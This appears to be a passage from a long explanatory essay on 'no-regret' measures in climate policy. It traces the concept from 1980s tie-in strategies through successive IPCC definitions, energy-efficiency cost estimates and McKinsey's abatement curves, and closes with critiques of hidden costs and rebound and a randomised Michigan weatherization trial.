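# No-regret measures in climate policy: what they achieved and what that implies for AI policy

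## What a no-regret measure is and where the idea came from

In climate policy, a no-regret measure is one that pays for itself even if the danger it guards against never arrives. For example, if loft insulation saves a household more on gas than it costs to install, the household comes out ahead whether or not burning gas warms the planet. Governments have relied on the idea since about 1990, at first to justify saving energy and later to justify preparing for floods, droughts and heat. Critics say it gave governments an excuse to put off emission cuts that would not pay for themselves. Some writers on artificial intelligence now recommend the same approach to the risks of AI, which are also disputed.

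A no-regret measure is one whose benefits equal or exceed its cost to society, not counting any benefit from mitigating climate change. Lower energy bills and less local pollution do count. Mitigation means cutting greenhouse gas emissions or removing the gases from the air, for instance by growing forests. The standard definition of a no-regret measure comes from a footnote in the 1995 *Summary for Policymakers* of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments. The footnote also calls these "measures worth doing anyway". The summary condensed a report by the IPCC's third working group, which the panel had restructured in November 1992 and asked to assess the economics of climate change, including mitigation and adaptation. Adaptation means changing how people live, build or farm so that a changed climate does less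 harm.

The idea of a no-regret measure depends on ignoring the measure's climate benefit. Write C for what a measure costs society, B for its ordinary benefits such as saved fuel, D for the climate damage it prevents if the danger is real, and p for the probability that the danger is real. A measure passes an ordinary cost-benefit test if B + pD is at least as large as C, so two people with different values of p can disagree about the same measure. But if B alone is at least as large as C, the measure passes for every value of p. Someone who expects a catastrophe and someone who expects no damage can then both vote for it without settling their disagreement.

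People disagree about D as well as p. In 1995 the IPCC found published estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon that ranged from $5 to $125 in 1990 dollars, and it endorsed none of them. Much of the damage also lies far in the future, so its present value depends on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which economists reduce the value of later gains and losses. At a rate of 1 per cent, $1,000 of damage a century from now is worth $370 today; at 5 per cent it is worth $7.60. The IPCC expected the question of the right rate to remain unresolved. A government that sticks to no-regret measures can avoid most of these disputes. It still has to discount the fuel savings, but only over the life of a boiler or a roof, and the choice of rate matters much less over such short periods.

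No-regret measures also have a political advantage. In *A historic opportunity*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff quotes the American politician Newt Gingrich, who complained in 2017 that the climate debate had linked the problem to a solution, so that anyone who accepted the problem had to accept the solution too. A no-regret measure weakens that link because people can support it even if they doubt the problem.

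Some outright opponents of climate regulation adopted the no-regret idea. In *Greenhouse Policy Without Regrets* (2000), published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, Jonathan Adler rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for rich countries. He thought it would cost a great deal and do little about the risk. He applied the no-regret label instead to his own proposal to remove government interventions that obstruct emission cuts or discourage cleaner technology. In a passage reprinted by the blog MasterResource, he wrote that a true no-regret approach means fewer government controls on economic activity.

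Adler's programme partly overlaps with the IPCC's 1995 summary, which also listed phasing out subsidies and regulations that raise emissions. But the same list included energy efficiency standards, the kind of control Adler wanted fewer of. So people who agree on what makes a measure no-regret can still disagree about which measures qualify. Since the test doesn't depend on the size of the climate risk, they argue instead about how well markets already work and whether governments can improve on them. The IPCC attributed the very wide range of cost estimates in 1995 largely to different assumptions on those two points.

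### From tie-in strategies to "no regrets"

The idea is older than the IPCC. In the 1980s Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, and his colleagues argued for what they called tie-in strategies. These tie protection against climate change to something society already wants, such as cheaper energy or cleaner air, so the effort is not wasted if the forecast proves wrong. Schneider traced the idea to a workshop that the American Association for the Advancement of Science held in 1979 for the US Department of Energy.

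Fischhoff took part in that project, which aimed to produce a 20-year plan for research on carbon dioxide. Four of its working groups studied effects on oceans and ice, managed land, wilder land, and economics and geopolitics. The fifth, which he joined, considered how societies and institutions might respond. He remembers Schneider, Elise Boulding, Lester Lave and Roger Revelle among the organisers. The US Department of Energy's *Environmental and Societal Consequences of a Possible CO2-Induced Climate Change* (1980), the research agenda that came out of the project, lists Revelle as chairman of the steering group and Boulding and Lave as members. Fischhoff says the larger plans ended with the 1980 presidential election.

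The meteorologist William Kellogg and the political scientist Robert Schware made the argument more fully in *Climate Change and Society* (1981), which they wrote for the Aspen Institute with money from the Department of Energy. Schneider commented on their drafts, and they worked part of a report by Lave into the text. They faced the same difficulty as every later advocate of no-regret measures. Climatologists could not yet predict regional changes in temperature and rainfall, and politicians were reluctant to spend money guarding against something that might never happen.

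Kellogg and Schware answered that the weather would go on fluctuating in any event. Droughts, floods and failed harvests were already doing harm, and most measures that would protect a society from slow climate change would also protect it from these, so they wrote that "these measures should be adopted in any case". They recommended protecting soil from erosion and salt, building reservoirs and irrigation works, keeping food reserves, and considering floods and storms in coastal planning. They also recommended energy conservation, which would reduce dependence on imported oil, and reforestation, because deforestation had already degraded soils in India, Nepal and parts of Africa. Finally, they called for better climate records and warning systems.

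In the IPCC's terms, some of these steps are mitigation and others are adaptation. In 1981, Kellogg and Schware called mitigation "averting" the change and adaptation "mitigating the effects". Their confidence that the measures would pay rested more on judgement than on calculation. They wrote that more reliable water supplies would "probably" be cost effective even if rainfall did not shift, and that the benefits of giving developing countries better weather science would "likely" exceed the costs. Still, they firmly concluded that nobody needed to wait for better evidence about carbon dioxide before starting, an argument aimed at people who wanted to delay. Walter Orr Roberts, who oversaw the study, added in his foreword that the public might accept the long-term strategies more readily if it could see the immediate benefits.

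It is unclear who first called this "no regrets". *Jan 30, 1989*, a post on the history blog All Our Yesterdays, connects the phrase with a speech James Baker gave that day as secretary of state in the first Bush administration, but does not quote him using it. Even if the speech made the phrase famous, someone may have used it earlier. By 1995 it was common enough that the IPCC used it in quotation marks and explained it in a footnote.

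### How the IPCC's definition changed

The IPCC returned to the term in its next two assessments. *No Regrets Options*, part of the 2001 report, defines no-regret options as ways of reducing greenhouse gas emissions that have negative net costs, because their direct or indirect benefits are large enough to offset what they cost. Read strictly, this excludes measures that exactly break even, which the 1995 version allowed. More importantly, the 2001 definition covers only emission cuts, so it leaves out adaptation measures such as sea walls and drought-resistant crops. Applying the same logic to adaptation means counting what a sea wall is worth against today's storms and leaving out what it would be worth against a higher sea.

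The 2001 text describes leaving out avoided climate damage as a convention. It briefly mentions a broader definition, under which a no-regret policy must also not prevent better outcomes later. That definition has not been adopted in the literature.

By 2007 the emphasis had shifted again, towards co-benefits, meaning gains other than less climate change. The 1995 definition already counted reductions in local pollution, but the IPCC's *Market efficiency* (2007) gives co-benefits a larger part. Many costing studies had found emission cuts with a negative cost once they counted co-benefits, and people commonly called these cuts no-regret options. The rule that excludes avoided climate damage from the calculation now appeared in a footnote. *Market efficiency* suggests that co-benefits may in some cases be about as large as the cost of the measure, although estimates are difficult to make and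 vary widely. This makes easy agreement somewhat less likely, because the value of cleaner air is easier to dispute than a saving on a fuel bill.

All three versions raise the question of why nobody has already taken a measure that more than pays for itself. The IPCC approached this question in 2001 with a graph of economic output against emission reduction. A curve on the graph, the production frontier, shows the most output an economy could produce at each level of emission reduction. An economy on the curve can cut emissions only by giving up output. An economy below the curve is wasting resources, so it can move towards the curve by cutting emissions, raising output or doing both.

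On this account, no-regret measures exist only if the economy starts below the frontier. Economists who model the whole economy from historical relationships (top-down models) have tended to assume that it starts on the frontier, and they therefore find that mitigation always costs something. Those who add up the engineering costs of particular technologies (bottom-up models) have mostly assumed that it starts below, and so they find savings. To that extent, each method's results follow from its starting assumption. The 1995 summary reported that the two kinds of model were converging, and that the remaining differences came from assumptions about how fast people adopt cost-effective technologies.

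The IPCC then set out three conditions for a no-regret potential. Markets or institutions must be failing in some way, for instance because buyers lack information or cannot get loans. Governments must be able to correct the failure at a cost below the gain. And they must decide to correct the failures that raise emissions. In the loft example, the owner may not know how much heat escapes through the roof, an information campaign has to cost less than the fuel it saves, and someone has to decide to run the campaign. A measure that benefits society may still leave whoever pays for it worse off. Factory owners who replace a dirty boiler may lose money even when the improvement in their neighbours' health is worth more than the loss, and they will keep the old boiler unless there is a subsidy or a rule.

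In 2007, the IPCC listed the double dividend as another possible source of no-regret measures. If a government uses the revenue from a carbon tax to cut taxes that discourage work or investment, the economy recovers some of the cost of the emission cuts, and under some circumstances the gain may exceed that cost. The IPCC also noted the objection that governments ought to remove bad taxes anyway, so climate policy should get no credit for removing them. A similar objection applies to other no-regret measures. A measure that is worth doing anyway might also have happened anyway, in which case its emission cuts belong in the forecast without climate policy and shouldn't be credited to the policy.

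In principle, the assessment of a no-regret option covers every effect on society apart from avoided climate damage. But the IPCC wrote in 2001, and repeated in 2007, that costing studies had used the concept in different ways and in most cases had not included all the external and implementation costs. External costs fall on people outside the transaction, such as neighbours who put up with noise or dust. Implementation costs are those of carrying out the measure, such as staff, inspections, advice and the time a family spends clearing its loft. Leaving costs out makes a measure look better than it is, which matters most when its benefits only slightly exceed its costs. Many entries on a published list of no-regret options may therefore not meet the list's own definition, and finding out how many would require evidence about their full costs.

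### Low-regret, win-win and minimax regret

People often use two related terms in place of no-regret, which hides the cost of the measures they describe. A low-regret measure has a small net cost if the risk does not materialise and a large benefit if it does. Suppose engineers build a new bridge half a metre higher than today's floods require. If the floods never worsen, the extra concrete will have wasted a little money. In the notation above, B is slightly less than C, and the measure is worth taking only for someone whose p is above a modest threshold. Someone who puts the risk at zero has no reason to agree to it.

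*Climate Change and Society* gives one such case. It recommends flexible and varied equipment, such as a power station that can burn more than one fuel, to help people adjust to a changed climate. It concedes that such equipment may raise costs and lower output, but defends it as insurance. Insurance is often worth buying, but the buyer pays for it even if no loss occurs.

A win-win measure serves two aims at once, such as a park that stores floodwater and gives a city somewhere to walk. A measure can be win-win whether or not the second gain covers its cost. The park may be a no-regret measure if the land was cheap and the city had few parks, or it may be an expensive scheme that only the prospect of worse floods can justify.

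In decision theory, "regret" also has a technical meaning, the gap between what a choice yields and what the best choice would have yielded in the same circumstances. The minimax-regret rule picks the option whose largest possible gap is smallest. A policy made up only of no-regret measures can do badly by that rule. If a government only insulated lofts and warming turned out to be severe, it would have good reason to regret the emission cuts it skipped.

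### Action "beyond no regrets"

The IPCC's 1995 summary for policymakers, which gave climate policy its definition of a no-regret measure, reported that most countries had significant no-regret opportunities. The same sentence gave three reasons for action "beyond no regrets". The first was the risk that climate change would do net damage to the world as a whole, which makes some emission cuts worth paying for. The second was risk aversion. People will pay more than their average expected loss to avoid a very large one, which is why they insure houses. The third was the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full certainty is no excuse for postponing action against serious or irreversible harm. The panel described its report as an assessment of knowledge, not a prescription, so these were rationales rather than recommendations. The finding about no-regret opportunities proved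 much easier to act on.

Going beyond no-regret measures reopens the disputes that the definition avoids, because a measure that isn't justified by its ordinary benefits can be justified only by putting numbers on p and D. The IPCC noted that such measures also impose costs on the present generation, and that countries then have to agree on how to share them. In developing countries, the panel saw potentially substantial low-cost ways to cut carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, but thought them unlikely to offset the rapid growth in emissions that economic growth would bring.

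The 1995 summary treated the cheap measures and the costly ones as parts of one portfolio. The gains from no-regret policies would pay for at least part of the rest, and the policies would leave more time to learn about the risk and bring new technology to market. Governments had to balance the risk of scrapping working power stations unnecessarily, if they cut emissions fast and the danger proved small, against the risk of having to scrap a later generation of power stations in a hurry, if they waited and the danger proved large. Some studies found that delay would cost little and others that it could cost a considerable amount, and the panel found no consensus.

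A writer in BuildingGreen, an American trade publication, noticed that the IPCC was arguing in its report for going beyond no-regret measures. The writer still welcomed the phrase, because everyone should be able to support such measures as a first step.

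## The case that energy efficiency pays for itself

Governments first used the no-regret argument to justify saving energy, and the arithmetic behind it is the same for a house as for a country. Suppose a family spends $1,000 on a retrofit, such as insulation and better windows, that cuts its fuel bill by $120 and its carbon dioxide emissions by 0.5 tonnes a year for 15 years. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the fuel savings are worth about $1,246 today, so the family gains $246. The retrofit prevents 7.5 tonnes of emissions, and dividing the net cost of -$246 by 7.5 gives about -$33 a tonne. Even with a negative cost, the family has to find $1,000 at the start, but it earns more than it would have by investing the money at 5 per cent.

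Whether the retrofit pays for itself depends on the discount rate. It breaks even at about 8.4 per cent, and at 10 per cent it costs about $12 a tonne. The result also depends on whether the family saves as much as expected. Even at 5 per cent, the gain disappears if the family saves $96 a year instead of $120, which is why researchers later ran field trials of efficiency programmes.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, made the same kind of calculation for measures across the American economy in *Findings and Recommendations* (1992). Their panel costed most of the efficiency measures at discount rates of 3, 6, 10 and 30 per cent. It included 30 per cent because households and firms often behaved as if they needed that return before investing in saving energy. A selection of the panel's estimates, in 1990 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, shows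 how much the rate matters.

| Measure | Cost per tonne at 6% | Cost per tonne at 30% | Possible cut (million tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home lighting | -$79 | -$61 | 39 |
| Commercial lighting | -$71 | -$42 | 117 |
| Commercial cooling | -$64 | -$26 | 81 |
| Home appliances | -$44 | $22 | 72 |
| Home heating | -$39 | $33 | 74 |
| Commercial ventilation | $1 | $141 | 32 |

Better lighting was profitable even for someone who required a 30 per cent return, but home insulation was profitable only for someone who would accept less. The "energy efficiency gap" is economists' term for the difference between the efficiency investments that look profitable on paper and the ones people make.

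The efficiency measures that saved more than they cost would have cut US greenhouse gas emissions by about a fifth from their 1988 level if everyone had adopted them. The National Academies panel thought a cut of roughly 25 per cent might be possible for less than $10 a tonne, equivalent to 11 cents on a gallon of petrol. This estimate allowed for partial adoption and included other cheap measures, such as replacing the refrigerant gases known as CFCs. But the panel acknowledged that most of the money-saving measures first needed changes to building codes, utility regulation and other institutions, and it had not estimated what those changes would cost.

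### Why people leave profitable savings unclaimed

One objection to these measures is that if they were so profitable, people would already have taken them. *Profitably Stabilizing Global Climate* (Lovins and Lovins, 1992) answered this with a joke credited to the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. An econometrician's granddaughter sees a $20 bill on the pavement and asks whether she may pick it up. The econometrician tells her not to bother, because if it were real, someone would have taken it already. Amory and Hunter Lovins ran the Rocky Mountain Institute, a Colorado research group that promoted energy efficiency.

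They also gave reasons why people and companies pass up profitable efficiency measures. Buyers know little about efficient equipment, and they demand a return on it about ten times as high as investors in energy supply do. Many utilities try to sell more power even where selling less would raise their profits. A car that does 20 miles to the gallon costs about as much per mile to own and drive as one that does 60, so drivers have little reason to care which they buy.

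The IPCC made the same argument in general form in 2001, using the production frontier, the curve that shows the most an economy can produce at each level of emission reduction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an economy produces 100 units of output and makes no emission cuts. If it used its resources as well as possible, it could produce 104 units with no cuts, 100 units with a 20 per cent cut, or a mixture, such as 102 units with a 10 per cent cut. It therefore starts below the frontier and can increase output without giving up emission cuts, or cut emissions without giving up output. On the IPCC's graph, all these moves lie in a triangle between the starting point and the curve.

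Outside the triangle, the economy has to choose between cutting emissions and maintaining output. A cut of 30 per cent might reduce output to 96 units. The 20 per cent cut does not reduce output from the original starting point, but it would have reduced it by four units, or nearly 4 per cent, if the economy had started on the frontier at 104 units. This is why the IPCC called the position of the baseline "the crucial question".

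Nobody can directly observe where an economy sits relative to the frontier. The frontier shifts with technology and the distribution of resources, and drawing it requires using market prices to add up unlike goods. The IPCC called the frontier uncertain for these reasons. Advocates therefore have to argue from particular cases of waste.

The National Academies panel explained some of the waste. If a company's maintenance department buys the light bulbs and its operations department pays for the electricity, maintenance gets no credit for buying efficient bulbs. In most American states, regulators let utilities profit from building power stations but not from helping customers use less electricity. The panel also gave a more general reason to expect waste. Better practices take time to spread, and people keep inventing new ones, so every advancing economy falls short of the best it could do.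 On that view, no-regret measures never run out, because new technology makes further improvements possible while the economy is still catching up.

Waste of this kind meets only the first of the IPCC's three conditions for a no-regret potential. Governments must also be able to correct it for less than the gain, and must decide to do so. The IPCC therefore called market and institutional failure necessary but not sufficient. Without such failures, people would already have made every profitable saving, but some failures cost more to fix than they waste. If badly chosen light bulbs waste $50 million of electricity a year and the only workable inspection scheme costs $60 million a year, the scheme would cost more than it saved.

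Politics can also hinder measures that make economic sense. Studies that the IPCC reviewed in 1995 found that phasing out fuel subsidies could cut global emissions by 4 to 18 per cent and raise real incomes. Governments often keep such subsidies to help particular groups, so the IPCC warned that they may be hard to remove.

### Why models disagree about the sign of the cost

The retrofit example is a small bottom-up calculation. Bottom-up analysts find negative costs because they compare the best equipment with the equipment people own. Most top-down models assume that the economy already uses its resources efficiently, so emissions fall only if energy becomes more expensive, which reduces output.

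The economists Alan Manne and Richard Richels modelled holding US carbon emissions steady until 2000, then cutting them to 80 per cent of the 1990 level by 2020. According to the National Academies' *A Framework for Evaluating Mitigation Options*, they estimated that this would cost between $0.8 trillion and $3.6 trillion in lost consumption through 2100, in present value. They reached the low figure by assuming cheap nuclear power, better carbon removal and steady gains in efficiency.

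The bottom-up method can count some savings twice if an analyst costs each measure separately. For example, if insulation halves the heat a house needs, a better boiler then saves only half as much fuel. Some modellers correct for this by choosing all the measures together at the lowest total cost. The IPCC's *Global, Regional, and National Costs and Ancillary Benefits*, from the 2001 assessment, reports higher costs from these models. But the models usually compare one ideal economy with another instead of starting from the inefficient economy that exists, so their results usually can't show whether negative-cost measures exist.

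Another difficulty is that bottom-up analysts usually hold prices fixed. If a country saved a great deal of electricity, electricity would become cheaper, and each further saving would be worth less. The National Academies panel accepted this criticism but still thought the method was better for comparing particular measures. Two of its members disagreed with their colleagues. Douglas Foy thought the method could overstate the net cost because it left out benefits such as cleaner air and energy security, while Robert Crandall thought its estimates were too optimistic, especially for transport.

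The energy models the National Academies surveyed assume that people have already taken every measure that saves more money than it costs, so they can't be evidence that no such measures exist. An engineer's list of savings also doesn't show that governments can obtain them cheaply. When the National Academies panel plotted the models' estimates alongside the engineers', the two roughly overlapped and differed mainly in the savings from efficiency.

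### The 10 to 30 per cent estimate

In 1995 the IPCC reported agreement that energy efficiency could rise by perhaps 10 to 30 per cent above baseline trends over two to three decades, at no net cost or at a net saving. The potential would be much higher over longer periods, as owners replaced more of their buildings and machines. Many of the evaluated programmes had benefits greater than their costs, though the panel wanted evidence from more countries.

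The 10 to 30 per cent figure describes gains in efficiency relative to a forecast, though people often read it as a cut in emissions. Suppose a country expects its emissions to grow by 40 per cent over 25 years. If it uses a fifth less energy than forecast, which is the middle of the range, and its mix of fuels stays the same, its emissions will still grow by 12 per cent.

The 1995 assessment also reported bottom-up studies finding that developed countries could cut emissions by 20 per cent within two to three decades at negligible or negative cost. Some found that cuts of more than half might eventually be possible without raising the total cost of the energy system. Most top-down studies of only holding emissions at 1990 levels put the annual effect on developed countries between a gain of 0.5 per cent of GDP and a loss of 2 per cent. The IPCC advised policymakers not to put too much confidence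 in the numbers from any one analysis.

### Amory Lovins and climate protection at a profit

Amory Lovins went much further than the IPCC. In their 1992 editorial, Lovins and Lovins argued that uncertainty about the climate was irrelevant to policy because almost every step needed to protect it would save money anyway. They held that those steps were "about enough to solve the problem if it does exist". Other writers had compared climate policy to insurance, and Lovins and Lovins replied that the premium was negative.

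Lovins and Lovins aimed this argument at the top-down models. Economists had estimated that meeting an early emissions target, proposed at a conference in Toronto, would cost the United States about $200 billion a year. Lovins and Lovins wrote that the economists had "the amount about right but the sign wrong", because efficient equipment would save about that much. In their view, the economists had based their estimate on the behaviour of people who had never had the chance to buy such equipment.

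In *Climate*, Lovins and Lovins (1997) used company records to support the claim that energy efficiency pays for itself. In 1981 the Louisiana division of Dow Chemical started a contest for workers' energy-saving ideas and accepted only those expected to return at least 50 per cent a year. The first 27 projects had an average return of 173 per cent, and the next year's 32 averaged 340 per cent. Over 12 years the division carried out almost 900 projects. Auditors checked 575 of them and found an average return of 204 per cent, compared with the predicted 202 per cent. By 1993 the projects were earning Dow $110 million a year. Southwire, a cable maker, cut its electricity use per pound of product by 40 per cent and its gas use by 60 per cent between 1981 and 1987.

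The Dow record is good evidence against the assumption that firms have already found every profitable saving. Dow had a strong incentive to save money and still missed projects that paid for themselves within months. Because the results were audited, optimistic forecasts are unlikely to explain them. The record is much weaker evidence about a whole country. The contest selected the best ideas at one site, and a small project with a very high return may save little energy. The 1997 paper also covers only companies that succeeded, so it can't show how often similar efforts fail.

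Lovins and Lovins extended the argument from such cases to the whole climate problem. They claimed that profitable energy savings would remove over half of the threat, farming and forestry practices that store carbon would remove about another quarter, and replacing CFCs would deal with the rest. They also pointed out that the opposing estimates depended heavily on the rate at which efficiency was assumed to improve by itself. In one model, raising that rate from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent a year cut the cost of a large emission reduction from $1 trillion to almost nothing. They noted that the actual rate had averaged 1.54 per cent between 1973 and 1995. However, oil prices jumped twice in those years, so some of the improvement was a response to expensive energy and might not have happened at steady prices.

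President Clinton took up this argument on 22 October 1997, when he told an audience at the National Geographic Society that "protecting the climate will yield not costs, but profits" if Americans did it right.

### McKinsey's cost curves

An abatement cost curve is a chart that ranks emission-cutting measures by cost per tonne. Each measure is a block whose width is the number of tonnes it could prevent in a year and whose height is the cost of preventing each tonne, so blocks below the zero line save money. The National Academies panel had drawn one for the United States. In 2007 the consulting firm McKinsey published a global curve in *A cost curve for greenhouse gas reduction*, an article in McKinsey Quarterly. The curve covered all the main gases, sectors and regions out to 2030.

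The consultants found possible emissions cuts of 26.7 billion tonnes a year at up to 40 euros a tonne. About 6 billion tonnes of these cuts, mostly in buildings and transport, would cost nothing or save money over the life of the equipment, and none would require people to accept less comfort. Together with some measures in manufacturing, these measures could almost halve the growth of world electricity demand, from 2.5 to about 1.3 per cent a year.

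The curve supported the claim that no-regret measures could cut emissions substantially, but not Lovins's claim that they were about enough. To limit greenhouse gases in the atmosphere to 450 parts per million, a target then under discussion, the world would have needed cuts of 26 billion tonnes a year by 2030. The profitable measures would have supplied less than a quarter of that. The McKinsey Quarterly article put the cost of meeting the target at about 500 billion euros in 2030, or 0.6 per cent of world GDP, if governments used all of the cheaper options. If they had to use more expensive ones, the cost could reach 1,100 billion euros.

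The consultants described the volumes as potential, not forecasts, and called their assumptions about future technology "clearly debatable", including the assumption that 85 per cent of coal-fired power stations built after 2020 would have carbon capture. Even the profitable measures depended on governments correcting market failures. McKinsey's *Pathways to a Low-Carbon Economy* (2009) presented a second version of the curve, with comments from an expert panel whose members did not necessarily endorse all of it. Enkvist, Dinkel and Lin later updated the curve, mainly to account for the effect of the financial crisis on expected emissions. The chart ranks measures from cheapest to most expensive, which makes it easy to read as a timetable, although critics dispute that order.

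### Cleaner air and recycled taxes

Co-benefits such as cleaner air can justify measures that savings on energy bills alone would not. Ayres and Walter (1991), in *The Greenhouse Effect*, estimated that burning less fossil fuel in industrial countries would prevent $20 to $60 of air pollution damage, including harm to health, for every ton of carbon dioxide avoided. They tentatively put the lower limit of the quantifiable climate damage at $30 to $35 a ton, so cleaner air alone might be worth about as much as that lower limit. They also thought the United States could cut emissions by about 25 per cent while saving energy users around $50 a ton. If it used those savings to offset the cost of further measures, it could possibly approach a 50 per cent cut at little or no net cost.

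Counting pollution damage can change the result for a doubtful case like the retrofit. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the family loses $87. If each ton of emissions it avoids prevents $60 of pollution damage, its neighbours gain $30 a year, worth $228 today, and society gains $141 overall. If each ton prevents only $20 of damage, the neighbours' gain is worth $76 today and society loses $11. Whether the retrofit is a no-regret measure can therefore depend on the value an analyst puts on clean air. In either case, the family will need an incentive to go ahead, because it still loses $87.

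A government can also push the cost of cutting emissions below zero by using carbon tax revenue to cut taxes that discourage work, an effect known as the double dividend. Suppose a carbon tax raises $100 billion, the emission cuts it causes cost $20 billion, and using the revenue to lower income tax adds $30 billion to output. The country ends up $10 billion better off before counting any benefit to the climate. The dividend would be smaller in practice, because a carbon tax also raises prices, which discourages some work. The IPCC reported in 1995 that some European studies had found slightly negative costs in this way. It also warned that a government could raise the total cost by spending the revenue on programmes that returned less than the private investment the tax displaced.

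The objection that governments should reform bad taxes anyway applies here too. The $30 billion comes from lowering income tax, which the government could have funded by raising some other, less harmful tax. The money counts as a benefit of climate policy only if the reform would not otherwise have happened. Ayres and Walter thought the promise of lower taxes on wages and income would win political support for a carbon tax, and they pointed out that no government had ever designed its tax system to be efficient.

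## Whether the promised energy savings appeared

In the retrofit example, a family gains $246 by insulating its home and replacing its windows. Economists ask why so many families forgo such savings if they are real. Advocates of energy efficiency blame market failures, such as landlords having to pay for insulation while their tenants get the lower bills. Sceptical economists suspect that the investments are worse than they look. Either explanation would produce an energy efficiency gap, so the gap alone doesn't show which is right. Whether efficiency programmes are no-regret measures depends on the explanation. A government can help families who lack information by supplying it, but if it persuades them to make poor investments, society loses money.

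### Costs missing from the estimates

An engineer's estimate usually covers the price of the equipment and the value of the energy it saves, but leaves out transaction costs, such as the time a family spends finding a builder, clearing the loft and waiting at home for the work. If the family in the example values that time at $300, its gain of $246 becomes a loss of $54. A government can reduce these costs but rarely remove them.

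Other hidden costs appear only after someone buys the equipment. In *Energy Efficiency Is Profitable* (2020), the Canadian energy economist Mark Jaccard describes buying eight compact fluorescent bulbs for $160 in 1988. He had calculated that they would pay for themselves in the ninth year of a rated ten-year life. He broke one the day he brought them home, two more failed within a year, and his children and dog knocked over two lamps. His wife disliked the light so much that she took bulbs out while he was away.

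New equipment tends to fail more often than familiar equipment, an expensive device costs more to replace, and its service may be slightly worse. A shopper who chooses the cheap bulb may be allowing for these drawbacks. Jaccard notes that compact fluorescents later became 80 per cent cheaper and much more reliable. As these drawbacks shrink, a measure that failed the no-regret test when it was new may pass some years later.

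A measure can also be profitable on average but unprofitable for many of the people who might buy it. Jaccard's bulbs had to be on for three hours a day to pay for themselves, and only a few lamps in his house were used that much. Similarly, suppose that half of all families would save $160 a year from the $1,000 retrofit and the other half would save $80. The average is still $120, but at a discount rate of 5 per cent the families with high savings gain $661 each and the others lose $170 each. An analyst who looked only at the average would expect every family to buy, and would report a large efficiency gap when the families who would lose money refused.

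Jaccard and his student Rose Murphy ran a model of the United States twice to see how much hidden costs matter nationally. They first assumed that efficient devices were perfect substitutes for ordinary ones and carried no extra risk, and they reproduced McKinsey's estimate of the profitable savings. When they added published estimates of the hidden costs and risks, the estimated savings fell dramatically. Their work was part of a comparison organised at Stanford University and completed in 2011, and Jaccard reports that the other teams reached similar conclusions. The result depends on the quality of the hidden-cost estimates, though, because researchers who infer a hidden cost whenever people decline to buy something will never find that people have made a mistake.

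### Rebound

People tend to use a device more when it becomes cheaper to run, which economists call the rebound effect. In Jaccard's example, a more efficient car should save its owner 400 litres of petrol a year, but extra driving reduces the saving to 300. He considers the effect modest for most direct uses of energy, since few people cook more when they get a more efficient stove.

Jaccard expects a larger rebound across the whole economy, because people invent new uses for anything that becomes cheap. He cites a history of British lighting by Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson. Between 1800 and 2000, the cost of a unit of light fell by a factor of about 3,000, and the amount of light people used rose 6,500-fold. The population grew only fivefold and the economy fifteenfold. Lamps became far more efficient, yet the country used more energy for lighting. This is weak evidence about what happens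 when a modern household that already has plenty of light buys a better bulb. Energy also became cheaper, so efficiency doesn't account for the whole increase.

Rebound reduces the emissions a measure saves, but it does not necessarily reduce the benefit to society. A family that keeps its house warmer after a retrofit presumably values the extra warmth at least as much as the money it could have saved. Such a measure can pass the no-regret test while doing little for the climate.

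### Jaccard's argument that the belief hinders progress

Jaccard promoted energy efficiency as chair of the British Columbia Utilities Commission from 1992 to 1997. The commission ordered gas and electricity companies to spend millions of dollars on information and subsidies for efficient equipment, but he later concluded that the subsidies had little effect on energy demand. In his chapter *Energy Efficiency Is Profitable*, he rejects the claim in the title as wishful thinking.

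Jaccard also thinks the belief that saving energy is profitable does harm. Politicians who don't want to tax or regulate emissions can use it to claim that the market will cut them on its own. Companies that pollute can praise efficiency for the same reason. However, he doesn't identify a tax or regulation that the belief delayed.

He still wants more efficiency, because replacing fossil fuels would be easier if the world's energy system were 10 or 20 per cent smaller than it would otherwise be. But he writes that promoting efficiency first is "to put the cart before the horse". He thinks governments should begin with carbon prices or regulations, which make energy more expensive and efficient equipment more worth buying.

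### A randomised trial in Michigan

Much of the dispute is about how much energy people save, which researchers can check against meter readings. In *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?*, Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018) checked the savings from the Weatherization Assistance Program, the largest home efficiency programme in the United States. It has improved more than 7 million low-income homes since 1976 at no charge to the residents. Before the work starts, an auditor inspects the house and enters its details into software that forecasts the savings. The programme pays only for efficiency measures whose forecast savings at least cover their cost.

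The economists could not bar eligible families from a federal programme, so they randomised encouragement to apply. They picked roughly a quarter of about 30,000 Michigan households at random and had staff telephone them, visit them and help them apply. The other households could apply without help. If the encouraged group then used less energy, the extra retrofits were the likely reason. For example, if encouragement adds 5 retrofits per 100 households and the whole group's energy use falls by 1 per cent, the extra retrofits must have cut use in those homes by about 20 per cent.

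The retrofits cut energy use by about 20 per cent, less than a third of the forecast reduction. A typical family saved $233 a year, where the auditors had predicted $653. Over 16 years, at a discount rate of 3 per cent, the savings were worth $2,920, less than the average retrofit cost of $4,585. If the families had paid for the work themselves, their annual return would have been -2.3 per cent instead of the forecast 11.9 per cent.

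The return to society was lower still. When a family uses less gas, it pays less towards the upkeep of the pipes, and other customers make up the difference. Fowlie and colleagues therefore valued the saved energy at wholesale prices. Even after they credited the retrofits with cleaner air and with $38 for each ton of carbon dioxide avoided, the return was -7.8 per cent a year. Without the climate credit, each ton avoided cost $201. If all the forecast savings had appeared, each ton would still have cost $38. On this accounting, the average retrofit could not have been a no-regret measure, because even then it would have needed the climate benefit to break even.

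The 20 per cent estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 8 percentage points. But when the researchers compared retrofitted homes with those of applicants who had not received a retrofit, they found a smaller reduction, of 8 to 10 per cent. The study covers poor households in one state during a burst of government stimulus spending, so the same work might have gone better elsewhere. Fowlie and colleagues looked for signs of this and found that most of the common measures cost no more than in a Wisconsin programme open to better-off homeowners, and that savings were no closer to the forecasts in homes retrofitted by contractors with more experience of the programme.

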